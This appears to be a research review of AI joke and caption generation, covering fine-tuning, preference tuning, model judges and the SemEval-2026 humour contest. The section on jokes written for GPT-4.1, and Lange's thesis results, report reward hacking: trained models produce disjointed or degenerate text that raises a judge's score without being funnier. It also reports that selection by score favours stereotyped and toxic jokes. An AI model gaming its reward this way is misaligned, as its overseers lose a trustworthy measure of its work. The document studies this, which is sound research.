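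In the first study, 32 people rated captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny), without being told that any came from an AI. The system's captions averaged 2.27 and GPT-4o's about 2.06, while the five most popular human captions for each photo averaged 2.35. The human captions' lead over the system was just short of statistical significance, with a plausible range of about zero to 0.16 points, so the system came close to captions that Instagram users had already favoured. *AI Humor Generation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same study, so the result predates the 2026 publication.

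A second study used photos that nobody had chosen for their comic potential. The system's average rating was 2.19 on ordinary snapshots, compared with 1.90 for GPT-4o, and 2.18 on museum art, compared with 2.00. For an abstract painting of tangled coloured lines, it wrote "how your charger looks when you leave for 5 seconds". All four averages were below 3, the rating for "somewhat funny".

The system combines prompting with fine-tuning. Kim and Chilton used 80 popular Instagram captions to fine-tune the model that wrote the captions, and they fine-tuned the ranking model too. The highest-rated caption in the first study described a man whose head seemed to have square corners as "minecraft character looking ahh", and its slang probably comes largely from that training. Kim and Chilton gave GPT-4o only a simple prompt, and they acknowledge that a more careful one might close some of the gap.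 The ratings therefore support the system as a whole but don't show how much each step contributed.

### When the funniest joke is an offensive one

Any method that generates many jokes and keeps the highest scorer will favour whatever raises the score. Dogra and colleagues found that this can include stereotypes and abuse. For each set-up, they kept the best of five punch lines, as scored by a program trained to predict how well a joke would do on Reddit. Their abstract reports that stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10 to 21% higher for humour, but these seem to be the largest gains for individual models. Averaged over all six models, strongly stereotyped jokes scored 0.891 and jokes without stereotypes 0.834, a gain of about 7%. The gain for severely toxic jokes was about the same.

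These scores came from programs, and the Reddit predictor may just have learned what Reddit users vote for. A language model that also rated the jokes showed a similar preference, but its ratings were generous, and it called 69% of the jokes without stereotypes "hilarious". Its humour ratings correlated only weakly with how stereotyped (0.10) and how toxic (0.21) a joke was.

The evidence from human ratings is even weaker. Dogra and colleagues reused an earlier collection of satirical headlines that people had marked as funny or not. Among GPT-4's headlines, eight of the 39 funny ones (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with five of the 55 others (9.1%), so the difference could easily be chance. The toxicity results are hard to take seriously because the labelling model also flagged more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

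Asking for clean jokes worked only partly. When Dogra and colleagues told models to complete the joke "without being offensive", the share of stereotyped jokes fell from 60.9% to 43.9% for one Mistral model and from 60.9% to 51.6% for an OLMo model. The share of toxic jokes fell by one or two percentage points. The researchers had taken their set-ups from jokes whose original punch lines were stereotyped, so ordinary requests should produce far fewer such jokes. For the OLMo models, stereotyped punch lines were slightly less surprising than others. A stereotype may be an easy way to finish a joke because so many people have used one before.

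If offensive material makes some jokes funnier, a model trained to avoid it will stop writing those jokes, and no prompt will reliably get it to write them. Comedians who write dark material have complained about this. Kim and Chilton had a similar problem when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o. The service rejected their training captions as "sensitive content", although Instagram had allowed them, so they had to use the older GPT-3.5.

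For most users, the loss is probably small. On Dogra and colleagues' own scale, jokes without stereotypes would score about 6% lower than the most stereotyped ones. Harsher jokes aren't always funnier, either. For a photo of a man smoking a cigarette while running a race, Kim and Chilton's system wrote a caption about racing to the hospital. It did worse than an Instagram user's "bro playing on max difficulty" and GPT-4o's mild pun about running on fumes. A violation only has to be wrong enough to notice, and the jokes about the cow and the tangled charger meet that standard without insulting anyone.

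## What fine-tuning changes

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer can train it to imitate good jokes, or have it write jokes and reward it for the better ones. Either way, a person or a program has to decide which jokes are good.

### Captions from *The New Yorker*

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest supplies an unusual amount of data for this kind of training. Every week, the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit about 6,000 suggestions. Visitors to a rating site mark captions as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. The average rating was 1.21, and even the top ten captions in each contest averaged only 1.82.

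The researchers used this data to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small instruction-tuned model. They began with supervised fine-tuning on randomly chosen captions, then tried two kinds of preference tuning, RLHF and DPO, on pairs of captions with clearly different ratings. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which does not change the model's weights. Mistral generated several captions, and the reward model from the RLHF experiment picked one.

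Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT-4 Turbo compared each set with ten captions by contestants and chose the funnier set. In a second test, GPT-4o picked the best caption from each set and compared those two. These are the shares of comparisons that the models won:

| Model | Whole set against the top ten | Whole set against ten median captions | Best caption against the best median caption |
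|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained on captions | 5.0% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 8.8% | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Best-of-N | 6.6% | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, untrained on captions | 54.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made Mistral worse, probably because most of the captions it learned to imitate weren't very funny. DPO helped, although its gain against the top ten was only about four cartoons out of 91. General post-training tends to narrow a model's output, but DPO made the captions more varied, possibly because its training pairs included many different human captions for each cartoon.

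RLHF and best-of-N used the same reward model. On whole sets of captions, RLHF did slightly better than best-of-N against the top ten but much worse against the median ones. Zhang, Jain and colleagues suggest that the reward model could rank ordinary captions fairly well but made more mistakes when training pushed Mistral towards unusual ones. Changing a single word can ruin a caption, so even a small change from training could make the captions worse.

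Claude 3 Opus did far better than any version of Mistral, but people rated it lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. Six paid raters preferred its captions to the contestants' top ten 34% of the time, and the magazine's former cartoon editor did so 1.6% of the time. Humour aside, the editor found the human captions more concise and better phrased. In a separate test, paid raters chose the top ten over captions ranked around 1,000th only about 58% of the time, so a 66% preference for the contestants over Claude is fairly strong for such raters.

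Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's models. Since then, researchers have made clearer progress on judging captions than on writing them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the better of two captions about as well as human experts. They also found mistakes in 89 of GPT-4o's 379 cartoon descriptions. In one, it described a snake swallowing another animal as a turtle. A model that writes a caption from such a description is unlikely to produce a good one. But correcting the descriptions raised the fine-tuned judge's accuracy only from 81.3% to 82.4%, so most of its improvement came from learning the voters' taste.

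### Learning from larger models

Ajayi and Mitra had language models write the training jokes for *HumorGen*. The prompts were 1,200 news headlines and word pairs from the SemEval contest. Two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote jokes in six comic personas. The Neurotic, modelled on George Costanza from the sitcom *Seinfeld*, worries about a tiny detail that nobody else has noticed. The Absurdist imitates the comedian Mitch Hedberg, and the others are a cynic, an optimist, an observer of everyday life and a wordsmith. Each prompt got four jokes from each persona, 24 in all.

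Llama 3.3 70B then judged all 276 possible pairs of the 24 jokes for each prompt. Ajayi and Mitra kept the ten highest-ranked jokes per prompt and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting 12,000 jokes. In the main version, the training data contained only the prompts and the finished jokes, not the personas' reasoning. The fine-tuning took about seven minutes, while ranking the candidates took about 132 node-hours.

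Llama's preferences had a large effect on the training data. The Neurotic won 63% of its comparisons and supplied 24% of the training jokes, while the Wordsmith won 35% and supplied 9%. One headline reported that Denzel Washington no longer watches movies. The response Llama ranked first was 42 words long and ended with a jealous television nominated for "Best Supporting Flatscreen". A 17-word joke that "even he's tired of seeing Denzel Washington on a screen" came 23rd out of 24, though many people might prefer it.

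To test the student, Ajayi and Mitra wrote or collected 400 new prompts of eight kinds, including facts about fruit, headlines and situations such as a vampire working in HR. Fifteen models wrote a joke for each prompt. Llama compared the jokes in pairs, and Qwen 2.5 72B repeated the comparisons as a second judge. These are some of the ratings:

| Joke writer | Llama as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
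| GPT-5 | 1336 | 1268 |
| Kimi K2, one of the teachers | 1260 | 1228 |
| HumorGen, supervised fine-tuning | 1128 | 1132 |
| HumorGen with DPO added | 1124 | 1138 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1059 | 1035 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before fine-tuning | 643 | 703 |

With Llama as the judge, the student leads Gemini by 69 points, so it should win about 60% of their comparisons. It should beat its earlier version about 94% of the time but lose to Kimi K2 about 68% of the time. A student that imitates its teacher can easily overtake models that write differently, but it has no obvious way to overtake the teacher.

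Preference tuning did not measurably improve on supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, Ajayi and Mitra made 6,000 pairs, each with one joke from Llama's top five and one from its bottom five. The result was statistically tied with supervised fine-tuning under both judges. Another method, which weighted each of the 24 jokes by its ranking, was rated lower, at 1071 with Llama as the judge. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that good examples matter more than the tuning method. But Llama's rankings had already determined which jokes the student was trained on, so pairs based on the same rankings may have added little new information. In the caption experiment, DPO followed fine-tuning on randomly chosen captions, which left more room for improvement.

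Ajayi and Mitra also trained versions of the student on the teachers' reasoning, to make them plan each joke before writing it. These versions usually received lower ratings. For a headline about Brazil hosting climate talks, the ordinary student compared the arrangement to asking an arsonist to sell insurance. The version that reasoned first wrote that it hoped Brazil could also fix its toaster. Ajayi and Mitra think the reasoning encourages the model to explain a joke instead of telling it, although the toaster joke is hard to understand without an explanation.

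### How far the HumorGen result can be trusted

Llama selected the student's training examples and was then the main judge in the evaluation, so the student may simply have learned to write what Llama rates highly. The second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had no part in selecting the examples and also rated the student above Gemini, which partly addresses this concern. But the student and one of the teachers are also Qwen 2.5 models, and model judges sometimes favour text from their own family.

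The result also depends on the prompts. Ajayi and Mitra separately tested 50 of the contest's headlines, the kind of prompt that the student had trained on. Llama rated Gemini 107 points higher on these, so Gemini should win about 65% of the time. Qwen still rated the student higher. Because the two judges disagree, their ratings are weak evidence that either model is funnier.

Human ratings could settle this, but three people compared only 60 pairs of jokes, and only five of those pairs compared the student's jokes with Gemini's. The model judge matched the raters' consensus only slightly more often than chance, and matched their individual votes only 52.4% of the time. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to write jokes that two larger models prefer, but it is still unknown whether people find those jokes funnier than Gemini's.

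The same doubt applies to the report's claim that its machine-written examples were better for training than human ones. When Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned the student further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. They attribute the drop to stand-up's reliance on live delivery. But Llama's judgments credited absurdity in 85% of the winning jokes in the main test, so a bias against Eli's style may also have lowered the rating. None of the 60 pairs that people compared included the version trained on Eli's jokes.

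### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

In an informal experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote jokes over many rounds for a similar judge, GPT-4.1, which scored them. The experimenters trained Qwen by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

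At first, GPT-4.1 scored only how funny each joke was, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When the experimenters added points for originality, Qwen learned to write absurd stories with extra jokes tacked on at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one such joke, featuring a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The experimenters then went back to a single score for humour but told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. Several jokes about the devil scamming people did well, and one about a timeshare in hell tied for first place.

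The winning joke in the last round began with a cat and a laser pointer, then added a talking cat, a firing, wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and a LinkedIn message sent by accident. Each turn is unexpected, but nothing connects them, so the reader has no second meaning to find. Scores rose steadily throughout training, but the experimenters found the top jokes much less funny than GPT-4.1 rated them.

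Other models made similar mistakes. When one reader asked Claude about the cat joke, it gave 6 out of 10 but struggled to explain what was funny. When the reader asked for complete honesty and said that some of the jokes would be bad, Claude 3.7 gave 3 and pointed out that the story was disjointed. Claude made the same criticism to another reader but gave the joke 7. o4-mini wrote a joke about someone who spends weeks analysing wheat and yeast, then realises "I was looking for my family history in my sourdough starter". The reader who had requested it couldn't work out what it meant, but GPT-4o and Claude rated it above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes.

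This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Only a handful of people commented on the jokes, and they knew where the jokes came from, so the experiment is weak evidence about how audiences would respond. It's better evidence about the training method, because the jokes visibly changed to suit GPT-4.1.

It also suggests how the same caption judge could help more as a filter than as a reward in the comparison between Mistral's sets and ordinary captions. Suppose that a judge overrates any joke with a bonus ending, and that one ordinary joke in 1,000 has one. When a program picks the best of ten ordinary jokes, such an ending will be among the ten only about 1% of the time. In reinforcement learning, each bonus ending gets a high score, which makes the model more likely to produce another. Eventually nearly every joke may have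 one.

### Rewarding surprise and relevance

A designer can try to prevent this by building a theory of humour into the reward and training the judge on human ratings. Lange (2026) did both in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The model's main task was to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. In a second task, it changed one word of a serious headline to make it funny. For example, in a headline about a report card for President Trump's first-year anniversary, a person had replaced "anniversary" with "kindergarten", and raters gave the result the highest possible score.

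For the captions, Lange trained a judge on the contest's ratings and combined its score with measures of surprise and relevance. In simplified notation, the reward was

$$r=\alpha J+\beta(\lambda_V V+\lambda_O O)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's prediction of how funny people will find the caption, $V$ is how relevant the caption is to the cartoon, and $O$ is how surprising it is. The other symbols are weights, which Lange varied between experiments. A separate language model, which didn't change during training, measured relevance and surprise.

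One cartoon shows two sharks talking, one of them with a mannequin in its teeth. A person wrote the caption "I had the tailor over for lunch". The tailor is surprising but obviously connected with mannequins, so the caption should score well on both surprise and relevance. "The trains are late today" would be surprising but irrelevant, and "I'm eating a mannequin" would be relevant but dull. However, "My mannequin is studying law" is both surprising and relevant, yet it makes no sense. The tailor caption works because having someone over for lunch has a second meaning, which neither measure covers.

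Lange first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on highly rated human captions, then trained it with GRPO to increase its reward. None of the resulting models was funnier than the one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Some were statistically no different from it, while others collapsed into degenerate text that received a high reward. DPO and another reinforcement learning method did no better. The tests suggested that the training procedure worked but the rewards provided no useful signal. The rewards reflected incongruity but not whether it was resolved.

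The judge also gave too much weight to surface features such as tone. For one cartoon, it ranked "I prefer it to the spray" above "Pachydermatologists", which people had rated higher. To get that joke, a reader has to see the hunters in the drawing as parasites on an animal's skin.

Lange then had people rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons: one by a person, one by the model after supervised fine-tuning, and one by the model after GRPO. Across 920 rankings, people strongly preferred the human captions and didn't rate the GRPO captions above the supervised ones. For one cartoon, the person had written "The turnoff to the Salt Lake is in Utah. This is Kansas." Both versions of the model wrote about a GPS instead, and GRPO changed the wording without improving the idea. The supervised caption said that the route would save "a month of gas", and the GRPO caption ended with "so I figured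 I'd take a crack at it".

The models worked from short written descriptions of the cartoons, while the human contestants saw the drawings, so the comparison with people wasn't entirely fair. That difference doesn't explain why GRPO failed to improve on supervised fine-tuning, since both models had the same descriptions.

Lange concludes that a good judge needs to know about the world and the audience's culture, and to reason about why a joke is funny. Zhou and colleagues' results support this only in part. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o picked the better caption in 73% of easy pairs when given a few examples in the prompt. Explanations by o1-preview raised this to 76%, but GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. Training on the voters' choices improved the result more than o1-preview's explanations did.

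### Training a writer or a selector

If a judge works better as a filter than as a reward, it may be better to train only the program that picks the joke and leave the model that writes it unchanged. Both kinds of system entered the 2026 SemEval humour contest. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that 37 teams took part, with methods that included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and ranking large numbers of candidates.

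The organisers named the contest MWAHAHA, for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". Online volunteers and paid raters compared jokes in pairs, and the organisers converted the votes into scores. Systems with different scores can share a rank when the votes can't reliably separate them.

In *SLPGFJWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Abbas and Abdul Rauf (2026) trained a model to write humour by fine-tuning it on a mixture of machine-written and human-edited jokes. Their method changes only a small part of the network.

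Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained a model of audience preference to choose among jokes. Claude and GPT-5 models first brainstormed associations with each prompt and combined them into 50 candidate jokes. The program removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the contest's rules, and the preference model then compared the remaining jokes and picked one. Tikhonov and Ivanov had collected 2,543 comparisons of machine-written one-liners from visitors to a website. They trained the preference model on these comparisons, except for those in which the visitor called both jokes good or both bad.

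These are the scores from the human votes, with the organisers' baseline for comparison:

| System | Method | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | One prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| Abbas and Abdul Rauf | Fine-tuned writer | 1080 | – | – |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov | Trained selector | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |

In English, the trained writer scored 39 points higher than the trained selector, a gap that would give it about 56% of the votes between them. The difference could be luck, because both were in the nine-way tie for first place, along with the baseline. In Chinese, the selector was in an eight-way tie in which the highest score was 1120, and in Spanish it came in the second group. Castro and colleagues report that their simple baseline tied for first in every part of the contest, including one for captioning moving images.

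Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adjust the selector to the contest's voters, but the competition's schedule didn't allow this, so they relied on the taste of their website's visitors. It predicted those visitors' choices 77% of the time, but only 61% of choices by Reddit users or by another group of paid raters. If its accuracy for the contest's voters was also about 61%, it would seldom have found the best of 50 jokes. They also used the same 17 features of humour for all three languages.

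The contest can't show whether training a writer is generally better than training a selector, because the two systems started from different models. A fair comparison would use one model and have people compare its jokes before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and when a selector picked them from a larger set.

The contest raises another doubt about model judges. *HumorGen* tested a joke-writing model Abbas published for the contest, and *Phi-2 Humor Generator (SemEval 2026 System)* describes a fine-tuned model of this kind with only 2.7 billion parameters. On 50 of the contest's headlines, Llama rated Abbas's published model at 791 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1248, so Gemini should beat it about 93% of the time. The contest's voters rated the entry from Abbas and Abdul Rauf equal to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash is a smaller model than Pro, and the entry may not have been the model Llama judged. If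 it was, Llama's ratings differ greatly from the voters'.

### Ability, data and reward

For small models, ability is clearly part of the problem. Caption training never brought Mistral close to Claude 3 Opus, which had no such training, and HumorGen's student model remained behind its larger teacher. Ability seems to limit large models less. Audiences have often rated their jokes about as highly as amateurs' jokes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a single prompt, shared first place with systems built for humour.

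The choice of training data matters when a model learns by imitation. Training on randomly chosen captions made Mistral worse, while training on selected jokes improved HumorGen's student, at least according to model judges. But better examples alone don't seem to be enough, since Lange trained on highly rated human captions and people still preferred the human contestants' captions by a wide margin.

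The reward is the most consistent obstacle to getting beyond imitation. Qwen3-8B learned to write stories that GPT-4.1 rated highly but that made little sense, and Lange's models either didn't change or found text that exploited flaws in the reward. Filtering with the caption judge improved Mistral's sets when they were compared with median captions, but RLHF with the same judge didn't. In all these cases, training could raise the score, but the score wasn't a good enough measure of what people find funny.

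Unlike InstructGPT, none of the models in these experiments was trained on human ratings of its own outputs. The caption judges were trained on ratings of human captions but then had to score machine-written ones, while GPT-4.1 and Llama replaced human raters altogether. The models trained to write were also fairly small, so a much larger one might learn more from the same rewards.

Collecting enough human ratings would be expensive but possible. Llama made about 331,000 comparisons to rank HumorGen's training jokes, and *The New Yorker*'s contest averages about 780,000 ratings a week. In 2024, Zhang, Jain and colleagues planned an online game that could provide such data by having the public rate captions by people and models together.
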